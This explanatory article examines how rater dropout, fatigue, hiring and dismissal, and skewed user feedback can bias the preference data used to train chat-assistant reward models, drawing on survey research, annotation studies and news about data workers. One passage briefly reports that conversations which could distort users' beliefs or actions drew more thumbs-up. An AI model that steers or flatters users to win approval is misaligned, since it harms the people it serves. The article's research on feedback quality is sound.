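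The rest of the explanation is that some of the differences faded. Among men aged 25 to 40 in 1968 who were still in the panel in 1989, 95% had been married in 1968, compared with 83% of men that age in the government survey. By 1989 the figures were 86% and 80%. Many of the stayers had been in a settled phase of life that later passed. Bias in a later round depends on the covariance between staying and people's judgments at that time. This covariance shrinks by itself if people leave because of something temporary, but not if they leave because of a fixed trait. For example, the share of these same men who were white was too high by four percentage points in 1968 and by five in 1989.

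About a fifth of the LISS panel, the fast attriters, left within a year. Only 21.6% of them had voted for the Christian Democrats in 2006, compared with 26.5% of the electorate. But losing them could raise the party's share in the panel by only about 0.8 of a point, because the bias is roughly their share of the panel (0.19) times the 4.2-point gap between them and the other members. The party's share of the active panel was 25.2% in April 2008 and 25.5% at the end of 2011.

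The same panel did worse on other questions. People over 65 made up 15.3% of the population but always less than 12% of active members, mostly because older people had declined to join. The covariance between participation and people's answers varies by question, so one dropout rate can go with different amounts of bias. A panel can therefore be nearly right about elections and wrong about questions on which older and younger people disagree.

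That pattern would explain the best-known finding on the subject. In 2008 Groves and Peytcheva combined 59 studies that measured the bias caused by people not answering surveys. The studies cover refusals of all kinds, including dropout from panels. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarise the result as very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. Two surveys with the same response rate can have covariances of different sizes or opposite signs, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

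The PSID's good averages may make the panel look more representative than it is. Male household heads with very low or very high earnings were more likely to leave than those in the middle. These losses partly cancel in an average, but they still narrow the spread of earnings. Earnings varied less in the 1989 panel than in the government survey, with a variance of log earnings of 0.49 against 0.62. Some of that gap probably predates the dropout, and a few very low earners may account for much of it. Still, a feedback panel could lose both the raters who most want refusals and those who most hate them, leaving nobody with strong views even though the average hasn't changed.

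### From surveys to raters

The formula holds for any group whose answers are averaged, so it applies to feedback panels. It also covers uneven participation. Replacing p, the chance of staying, with n, the number of comparisons a person is expected to supply, gives a bias of Cov(n, y)/mean(n). A lurker who rates every second batch counts half as much as a stayer. In the earlier example of ten raters, nobody had left, but one fan of short answers supplied 100 comparisons and nine opponents supplied ten each. The formula gives a bias of about 43 points, which raises the measured support for short answers from 10% to 53%.

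Findings about who leaves transfer much less well, since they differ even between surveys of the general public. Satherley and colleagues found that agreeableness made no difference in New Zealand, whereas Lugtig had found that people who left the Dutch panel quickly were more agreeable than those who stayed. A German study found that openness to experience was the most reliable predictor, but it hardly mattered in New Zealand. There is therefore little reason to expect any of these results to describe contractors paid to compare chatbot answers.

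The reassurance from the PSID applies only partly to feedback panels. It depended on the differences between leavers and stayers being small and partly temporary. Irritation with one clumsy release of a model may well be temporary, as a marriage or a year of good earnings can be. A settled dislike of long answers may be more like a fixed trait, and we can't tell from the survey record which kind of preference departing raters have. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that dropout distorted relationships, such as the effect of education on earnings, less than it distorted levels, such as average earnings. Social scientists mostly care about relationships, but a standard reward model learns a level, the pooled share of raters who prefer one answer to another.

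Covariances may well be larger in feedback work. A developer can dismiss raters because of how they judge, which ties p to y directly, whereas the PSID did not drop people for earning too little. The material can also tie p to y, as when violent content leads the raters it distresses most to quit.

A survey panel that starts from a random sample also has a known relationship to the population it was drawn from. The formula measures bias relative to the panel's original members. If they were volunteers or hires whom a vendor found convenient, the panel can differ greatly from the public even with no dropout bias. Fitzgerald and colleagues could compare their panel's earnings and marriages with those in a government survey. No statistical office collects figures on how many adults prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, so a developer who wants a similar comparison has to pay for it.

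## Fatigue: how judgments change among people who stay

In the dropout formula, each member's judgment is fixed, so a panel's average can change only when people leave. But someone who has rated for six months may judge differently than she did in her first week. Fatigue is a change in judgment caused by the length or burden of the work. It may build up over one long session and disappear overnight, or build up over months and last.

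There is very little direct evidence about fatigue among people who train chat assistants. Most of the evidence below comes from annotation studies, several of which had only two or three annotators.

### Why one person gives two answers

Suppose a rater chooses poem X over poem Y in March, then chooses Y when she sees the same pair in June. Fatigue may explain the change, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

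The first is ordinary noise. If she would pick X 85% of the time, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. About a quarter of her repeated judgments would differ even though she hadn't changed. Questions open to more than one interpretation produce a lot of this noise. In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a chatbot gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same rater gave the reply 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

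She may also have changed her mind. In that case her June answer is her real preference, and a developer who wants current opinion should use it.

The last possibility is panel conditioning, the survey term for changes caused by repeated questioning itself. A rater who has compared two thousand answers may notice padding that most users would miss. She isn't tired, and her judgment may be sharper than it was, but she has become less like the people she is supposed to represent. This is a problem if the panel is used as an opinion poll, but it may be an advantage if the raters are there to apply the developer's standards.

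### Satisficing

Tired people often do what survey researchers call satisficing, which *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes as choosing a good-enough category without weighing every option. Some respondents go further and give false answers to shorten a questionnaire.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater can satisfice by always picking the response on the left, choosing at random, or pressing "about the same" if the interface allows ties. She can also read only the opening lines, or pick the longer response without reading either. If the task asks for separate scores on accuracy, tone and so on, she can form one overall impression and copy it into every box. The recruitment platform Prolific found something like this in its own data, where most of what people recorded was a single overall preference. That doesn't prove low effort, since people may sincerely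 think one response is better in every way.

These shortcuts affect the reward model differently. If the interface shuffles the two responses, always picking the left one is the same as choosing at random, which shrinks the gap between their scores without changing which is higher. Picking by length is worse because it teaches the reward model to favour longer responses. Suppose attentive raters have no overall preference for length and choose the longer response half the time, while tired ones judge by length alone in one comparison out of five. The longer response then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score longer responses about 0.4 higher.

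Kern and colleagues ran a large randomised experiment that is relevant here, though it used tweets rather than chatbot answers. They recruited 917 American crowd workers, who each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Some workers answered one question for all their tweets before answering the other for the same tweets. This group marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when the offensive-language question came first and 54.4% when it came second. When the two questions alternated tweet by tweet, their order made almost no difference to the offensive-language figure (58.5% and 58.8%), which suggests that the long first block affected later judgments.

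The order of the labeling tasks may have mattered for reasons other than tiredness, since someone who has just looked for hate speech in 50 tweets may set a higher bar for "offensive". Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue only as a possible explanation for a related finding, that models predicted offensive-language labels less well when annotators had given them in the second block. They found no such pattern for hate-speech labels.

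Task format may affect how quickly people tire. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared ways of judging two model outputs side by side. By its measure, quality fell more than twice as fast over a session with ordinary either-or choices as with a format based on fuzzy sets. But each format had only five annotators, so one or two unusually diligent people could account for the difference.

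### Longer runs and falling agreement

The most detailed record of annotators apparently tiring is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral and so on. After a training round, they worked through seven batches over about ten weeks, and the software recorded the time of every label.

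Agreement between the three students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. The average number of identical labels they gave in a row also rose, from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" labelling.

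But even a fully attentive annotator produces runs of identical labels. In a shuffled sequence, the average run length is 1/(1 − s), where s is the chance that two tweets picked at random have the same label. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so s is 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or about 0.38, and the expected run length is 1.6. The students' average started slightly below that and ended slightly above it. A batch in which 60% of tweets were neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give an average of about 1.85 with no loss of attention. Run length alone therefore doesn't show whether a student was tired or the batch had more of one kind of tweet.

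Longer gaps between the students' labels might also explain the falling agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65, and such gaps became common in the later batches as tests and deadlines approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time share a similar state of mind and similar standards. The students could not see one another's labels, but they may have been sitting together, which would make the 0.98 less impressive. Working speed did not predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high.

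In other projects, agreement falls because the group has changed. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items in one round, but agreement fell to 39% in the next, when a new annotator joined two of them. The new annotator saw stigma in 67% of items, while the two returning annotators saw it in 30% and 25%. A manager looking only at the agreement figures might have mistaken the drop for fatigue.

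### Asking the same person again

A more direct test is to show people items they have already judged, without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which language models use heavily. Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages from papers on language technology and marked whether the phrase annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early passages reappeared later under new identifiers, so each annotator had 80 hidden repeats.

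The first annotator gave 61 of the 80 the same label again, and the second did so for 67. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The second switched to it twice and never away. These results are a useful contrast to the sentiment study, but they can't rule out drift. When only two labels change, chance alone would make both change in the same direction half the time. Even if all the changes went in the same direction, there would have to be at least six before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical test.

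The second annotator's standards may have shifted between the two batches, which the repeats could not easily detect because each batch had its own. This annotator found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either. The change came after the team had analysed the first batch. The other annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on, and marked more uses as annoying in a later, separate set. This is closer to panel conditioning than to fatigue. Both annotators had also expected to find recent papers more annoying, so they are poor stand-ins for paid raters with no stake in the result.

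*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest in which ten people returned after three days to judge pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, with their earlier choices hidden. They again preferred 34 of the 46 answers they had first called "much better" (73.9%), but only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%).

This sample is too small to establish that weak preferences are less stable, though that would make sense. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the plausible range is about 60–84% for strong preferences and 41–74% for slight ones. The real uncertainty is larger because ten people supplied all 75 comparisons. The study's final data included 87 participants, and the few who returned may have been more careful than the rest.

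The three-day gap is also too short to reveal much about fatigue over months of work, but the retest gives a rough baseline for noise. If a quarter of strong preferences change within three days, finding that a quarter have changed after six months is no evidence of fatigue. The study excluded slight preferences from its modelling, whereas the standard reward model counts them in full.

### Anchor items

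Each round of feedback uses outputs from a new model, so a shift in the panel's choices may come from the raters or from the outputs. Developers can help separate the two by repeating a fixed set of comparisons, called anchor items, in later rounds.

Suppose raters choose the shorter answer 60% of the time in the first round, both on that round's new material and on the anchors. By the sixth round they choose it 72% of the time on new material and 64% of the time on the anchors. The anchors haven't changed, so the panel accounts for about four points of the rise. If the panel's shift is the same on old and new material, the other eight come from the new outputs, perhaps because the latest model's long answers are more tedious.

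The developer should then look separately at people who judged the anchors in both rounds, because those four points could also come from a change in membership. If the same people have shifted, the timing offers some clues about why:

| Cause | What the anchors would probably show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Changes in both directions, at a steady rate |
| Fatigue | More changes or shortcuts late in a session or contract, perhaps fewer after a break |
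| Panel conditioning | A shift that grows with experience and is absent in new recruits |
| A change in public opinion | A similar shift in new recruits |

These patterns can overlap, and a rater who changes her mind for private reasons may look just like one whom the work has changed.

Anchors also work badly if raters recognise them. Reversing the order of the two responses makes recognition less likely, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that reversed the order after a long delay. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, and repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. When raters choose which response they prefer, reversal also helps detect those who always pick the left one, because they will switch to the other response. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend order checks for detecting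 satisficing.

Questions with obvious answers are a poor substitute for anchors. The same similarity study included pairs of identical responses as an attention check, and the annotators gave 46 of the 48 pairs the highest score. They were clearly paying attention, yet they changed up to a third of their ratings on ordinary pairs. A developer who wants to detect changing preferences needs anchors on which reasonable people disagree.

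Even good anchors miss some problems. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeated comparison, even when the answers switch sides. A rater who has always taken "helpful" to mean "comforting" will also pass, even though her colleagues take it to mean "informative".

### Distress that many raters share

Random errors by tired raters partly cancel out, but a shared tendency does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could produce such a tendency. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and put off practical advice. They present no data showing that this has happened.

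Journalists and researchers have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful text, who may see violent material all day with little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They could experience similar strain if vendors move workers between the two jobs, or if the comparisons themselves involve abuse or self-harm.

The arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the share of judgments that would favour a comforting response if nobody were distressed. If a fraction f of judgments come from distressed raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing that response by δ, the overall share becomes

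p₀ + f × δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a share of 50% becomes 53%, and the gap in reward scores rises from zero to about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

The errors don't cancel because they share a direction. A thousand unconnected raters would produce the same three-point shift if distress pushed each of them the same way. Shared working conditions make a common direction more likely and the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 whose judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The usual check on a reward model, whether it predicts judgments left out of training, would not help if those judgments came from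 the same distressed panel.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and borderline cases between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model and measures, for example, how soon validation appears, how much validation there is relative to practical redirection, and how often the model uses clinical language. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, the auditor also collects human replies from peer-support forums as a baseline. Under the hypothesis, a model that is simply warm will be warm on all prompts, while one that has absorbed distressed raters' preferences should show the pattern strongly on trauma and loneliness and hardly at all on factual questions.

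A positive result would show only that a model has this style. Well-rested raters could produce the same pattern, since many people would comfort a grieving person before giving advice but would not do so for someone asking about train times. A company could also have trained the model this way on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the audit cannot identify the cause. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B. That model's newly collected preference labels came from GPT-4o, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect of distress on people.

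A better test would need the developer's own records. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow as she sees more distressing material, even after accounting for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions. Comparing her ratings of hidden anchors before and after a difficult assignment would be a good way to check. Exhaustion could also have the opposite effect, making raters impatient with emotional language.

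### When tired raters leave

Fatigue can also lead to dropout. In the Dutch LISS panel, the questionnaire about household finances seems to have had this effect. If raters behave similarly, the signs of fatigue may fade because the tired raters have left.

Suppose 60 members of a panel always prefer long answers and 40 always prefer short ones. Many of the 40 rate in the evening after another job, and after some months all 40 are so tired that they decide half their comparisons at random. Each now picks the short answer 75% of the time, so short answers get 30% of the panel's votes, down from 40%. When comparisons are repeated without the panel members' knowledge, they give the same answer both times in only 85% of cases.

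Then half of the tired group quits. Consistency rises to 91%, while support for short answers falls to 19%. If the other half leaves too, consistency reaches 100%, and nobody left on the panel prefers short answers. Someone watching only the quality figures would see steady improvement and miss the loss of support for short answers.

The people who stay are not necessarily the most careful. A rater who reads every word may burn out in a month, while one who picks the longer answer at a glance could continue for years and score perfectly on hidden repeats. A developer who removes raters for inconsistency can lose careful people even sooner, by dismissing them when they are tired but have not yet quit.

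## Who joins, who is removed and who supplies most of the feedback

Survey panels lose members mostly because people choose to stop answering. The make-up of a feedback panel also depends on whom a company hires and dismisses, which users give feedback, and how many judgments each person supplies. Some of these factors can skew the data in the first round, before anyone tires of the work.

### Who takes rating work

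Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $130 each. Many of the contractors are white-collar professionals.

Conditions look much worse in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The union's branch for Alphabet workers ran the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and was paid for 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task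 accurately.

People with grievances may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But such conditions would favour some people over others. Someone who fits work around school runs can't easily wait hours for a task, and a slow, careful reader may give up on a job with tight time limits. A survey of working conditions cannot show whether those people want different things from an assistant.

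Raters also sort themselves between tasks. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowd workers either asked the model for help or tried to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic warned workers on the second task that they might see upsetting content, and often invited them to switch to the first. This may have left the judgments about harm to people who are not easily upset.

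### Which users click

Users rarely rate what AI assistants produce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings came from about 2% of conversations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* that users gave thumbs ratings to fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI.

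Products often give people little reason to provide feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which reports on studies at eBay, found that requests for feedback often failed to mention any benefit to users. "Your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. People who respond anyway may be unusually helpful or annoyed. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which studies recommendation platforms, cites earlier research suggesting that more expressive people are overrepresented in ratings there.

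*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as missing not at random, because a user's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. It cites a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive although the estimated true quality was 83%. If both figures are right, the odds of satisfaction were 83 to 17 among all users and 34 to 66 among those who clicked. Dividing the first by the second shows that dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% is itself the output of a correction that the same researchers had described in an earlier publication.

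Morandi and Viswanathan also ran a simulation on a public dataset, using quality scores from GPT-4 in place of users' true opinions. When they made some answers more likely to attract a click, the plain average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 points. Because no real users took part, the simulation shows only how large the error could be if people click in the assumed way.

Some of the users who give feedback are satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was below average when a conversation contained signs that the person had already acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret. A rating given on the spot can fail to reflect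 such regret, since few people are likely to go back and change it.

Companies can also track what users do instead of asking for ratings. In Asta's paper-finding tool, users clicked a link on at least 15% of reports, far more often than they left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But behaviour is selective too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example that people often copy a good factual answer to keep it, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even one they enjoyed. A system trained only on copying could learn to favour reference material over conversation.

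### How a few raters supply most of the data

Among paid raters, differences in weekly hours are multiplied by differences in length of stay. Suppose 10 of 100 raters work 30 hours a week for 20 weeks, while the other 90 work three hours a week and leave after ten weeks. The ten put in 6,000 hours in total and the ninety put in 2,700. If everyone works at the same speed, a tenth of the raters supply 69% of the judgments.

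Because the standard loss counts comparisons rather than people, those ten have more influence on the reward model than the other ninety combined.

The developer therefore knows less about the range of people's tastes than the number of raters suggests. A common way to approximate the effective number of raters is to square the total hours and divide by the sum of each person's squared hours. Here the result is about 21, so the 100 raters provide about as much information as 21 equally active ones. Counting departures is also misleading, because the panel loses as many judgments a week when one full-timer quits as when ten of the others do.

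Early in Anthropic's 2022 human feedback project, roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of the data. The datasets eventually held about 162,000 comparisons, so if that share had lasted, those 20 workers would have averaged about 6,500 each. Anthropic reviewed the conversations of its most prolific workers and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep.

Only 3 of the 28 select workers for whom Anthropic reported demographics were 45 or older (11%), compared with 45 of the 115 general workers (39%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The select group also had a smaller share of people without a college degree (18% against 35%), but with only 28 people that difference could easily be chance. Neither comparison shows whether the two groups preferred different answers.

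The workforce also changed during the project. Anthropic's researchers thought worker quality had probably improved as a result, and warned that this complicated their test of whether frequent retraining made the model better. This is a rare acknowledgement of a changing panel in a real training project, but the researchers did not measure whether the workers' preferences had also changed.

Developers can avoid this concentration by giving everyone a similar amount of work. PluriHarms, the newer dataset of harm ratings, records who made each judgment and comes close to an even split. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts from it and found that its 100 raters had supplied 673 of the 700 possible pairs of ratings. But PluriHarms is a research dataset, and a company that pays by the task and needs labels quickly has reason to let its fastest workers do more.

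### How rating work ended in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Mercor cancelled Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 data labelers at its peak. According to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Mercor gave notice on 11 November, citing "project scope changes". It then offered the workers places on a new project, Nova. Wilkins, citing Business Insider's reporting in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, describes the work as nearly identical but paid at $16 an hour instead of $21.

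Mercor invited everyone from the cancelled project back for about a quarter less pay. The selection happened when people decided whether to return, because the cancellation itself had removed everyone, whatever their preferences. One contractor told Business Insider that workers had wanted to boycott the offer but could not afford to. If those with other options mostly refused, the new panel would lean towards people who badly needed the money.

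Dismissals select people more directly. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document he obtained. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told him it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

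Using AI to do the work is a good reason to remove someone, since the developer is paying for human judgment and not getting it. But it is hard to identify the right people. The projects forbid reviewers to use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable, and tell them to judge the overall pattern instead. Warning signs include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and finishing very quickly. A fast worker with a formal writing style could show all of these without using AI. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. Without an explanation, an innocent worker has a harder time objecting.

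Some bad raters may escape such checks. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. If attentive raters prefer the better response 80% of the time, and one rater in twenty reverses every choice, the better response still wins 77% of comparisons. So one saboteur in a large panel does little damage, as the contractor suspected.

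The largest removal came when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where companies had paid people to do small online tasks since 2005. It had reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers at its peak (TechRadar, *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*). Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*) and closed the service permanently on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

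Customers had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. Workers had until 30 November to check their payment settings, a month longer than Amazon first allowed. Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, can no longer send jobs to these workers.

The closure of Mechanical Turk removed every rater at once from panels recruited entirely there, while panels that also used other platforms lost only their Mechanical Turk raters. Anthropic's 2022 project, for example, drew about 80% of its data from Mechanical Turk and hired other workers through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour instead of by the task. The closure also makes past dropout harder to study, because developers can no longer use the platform to find former raters and show them the old comparisons again.

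Replacing human workers would not always have been a clear loss. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study finding that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI to complete their tasks.

Amazon had also been removing individual workers for years, sometimes by mistake. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, Krista Pawloski, a lead organiser of the workers' group Turkopticon, writes that Amazon removed people without explanation every few months and that the group helped more than 1,000 people fix erroneous suspensions. Her account shows that people may disappear from a panel for reasons unrelated to their willingness to work or the quality of their judgments. However, it is an opinion piece by a campaigner, and the figure covers only people her group helped, so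 it can't provide an error rate.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Companies usually justify removing raters as quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues used the harm ratings in PluriHarms to provide unusually detailed evidence about what a consistency filter would do. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied across random groups of prompts. A ratio near zero means the rater scores everything within a theme alike, while a ratio near one means the scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts.

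They then simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if at least three scored it above 50 out of 100. Their main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and moves the mean rating by more than 13 points.

Both figures probably overstate the filter's effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the whole panel's average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. According to an appendix, 17 prompts' labels flip when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 flip when only the less consistent ones do. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of both counts as a share of PluriHarms's 150 prompts. The filter would cause only the 17 flips, or about 11%.

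An 11% change is still large for a quality check, and it tends to fall on prompts where opinion is closely divided.

Some of what the filter removes is surely noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also compared each rater's scores for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of these pairs the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical request, which is hard to explain as a considered view.

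But their filter relied on variation within themes, which can also come from careful judgment. A rater who scores every prompt about weapons at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 20 would have a ratio of zero, because her scores don't vary within a theme. A second rater might give 90 to requests for practical instructions and 20 to general questions, whatever the theme. If each theme contains an even mix of the two, his ratio is about one, the same as if he had scored at random. The filter would remove him even though he applied a clear rule throughout.

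The dataset also has no distinct group of bad raters, because inconsistency varies gradually from person to person. Any cut-off is therefore partly arbitrary, and a cut at the median discards half the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Similarly, filters for ordinary users cannot distinguish divided tastes from carelessness using clicks alone, as Cai and Li illustrate with a short calculation. Suppose users choose model A over model B in 60% of comparisons. They may all be paying attention but have divided tastes. Or they may all prefer A but pay attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise pick at random, which also gives 60% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5).

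Cai and Li suggest estimating the true preference rate separately, by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen prompts. This makes the calculation possible, but the judges' tastes then affect which users count as attentive. The method also assumes that all users ask about the same mix of topics, so someone who mostly asks questions that both models answer equally well will seem to be choosing at random.

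Hidden repeats are a fairer basis for removing someone because they compare a rater's answers with her own earlier answers to the same items, rather than with the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. At that cost, it is hard to justify removing people for disagreement alone.

### Do raters' judgments predict who leaves?

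None of this evidence directly measures selective attrition among the people who train AI systems. The studies and news reports describe who joined, how much they did and how some lost their work, but none links raters' departures to their earlier judgments.

A company with the right records could easily check whether people who left before the fourth round had chosen differently from those who stayed, using comparisons that everyone judged in the third. It would need to know who made each judgment, when each person left, and whether they resigned or the company removed them. Anthropic could identify its most prolific workers in 2022, so at least some developers have had part of this information.

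Asta comes closest, although its users are researchers looking for papers rather than paid raters. Haddad and colleagues found that first-time users who gave a thumbs-up were likely to return, while those who took no action were the least likely to. This fits the idea that satisfied people stay, but people who click anything may just be more interested in the tool. After the first visit, clicking a link to a paper predicted return at least as well as a thumbs-up did.

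The quality of the reports also made some difference. People returned 62.3% of the time after a report that an AI judge rated as high quality, and 54.7% of the time after one it rated as low quality. If new users were split evenly between the two kinds, those who received a high-rated report would make up about 53% of the people who returned, a small shift from 50%. These figures reflect the AI judge's opinion of the reports rather than the users' own.

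Haddad and colleagues used internal identifiers to work out who came back, but left them out of the public dataset to protect users' privacy. Researchers outside the institute therefore can't connect one person's behaviour across visits, which limits how much further they can take this analysis.

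## How a changed panel changes the reward model

Simple arithmetic shows what a reward model would learn if the raters who leave judge differently from those who stay. Researchers have also trained models on feedback from groups chosen to differ, to see how much the difference matters.

### A preference that switches when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a panel has 1,000 raters, split evenly between groups A and B. Raters in group A choose response X over response Y 80% of the time, and raters in group B do so 30% of the time. If everyone judges the pair once, X wins 55% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores X higher than Y by log(0.55/0.45), about 0.20.

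Group A then loses 30% of its remaining members each round, while group B loses 10%. Within each group, leaving has nothing to do with how a person judges, and the people who stay keep their original tastes.

| Rounds of dropout | Group A | Group B | Share choosing X | Reward gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 55.0% | +0.20 |
| 1 | 350 | 450 | 51.9% | +0.08 |
| 2 | 245 | 405 | 48.8% | −0.05 |
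| 3 | 172 | 365 | 46.0% | −0.16 |

By the end, a reward model trained on the latest judgments favours Y. It switches in the second round, when group A falls below 40% of the panel.

The covariance formula for dropout bias gives the same answer. The chance of lasting three rounds is 0.7³ = 0.343 for a member of group A and 0.9³ = 0.729 for a member of group B, for an average of 0.536. The average of p × y is (0.343 × 0.8 + 0.729 × 0.3)/2 = 0.2466, and the product of the separate averages is 0.536 × 0.55 = 0.2948, so the covariance is −0.0482. Dividing it by 0.536 gives a bias of −0.09, which lowers X from 55% to 46%.

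When the two groups are the same size, the covariance is the difference in retention times the difference in preference, divided by four. Here that is (0.343 − 0.729) × (0.8 − 0.3)/4.

Keeping old comparisons would delay the switch, but only for responses the original panel had judged. If the developer combined the original judgments with those from all three later rounds, X would still win about 51% of the total.

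Majority voting has the opposite effect. When several people judge the same pair, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats training on feedback as a kind of voting. If the whole panel voted on this pair, the label would change from X to Y and wouldn't show how close the vote was. If three randomly chosen raters voted on each comparison, X's share of the labels would fall from 57% to 44%, a bigger drop than in the raw judgments.

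### The voting rule behind the reward scores

With two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to whichever gets more votes. Developers usually compare many responses to similar prompts, so the ranking also depends on how training combines the votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

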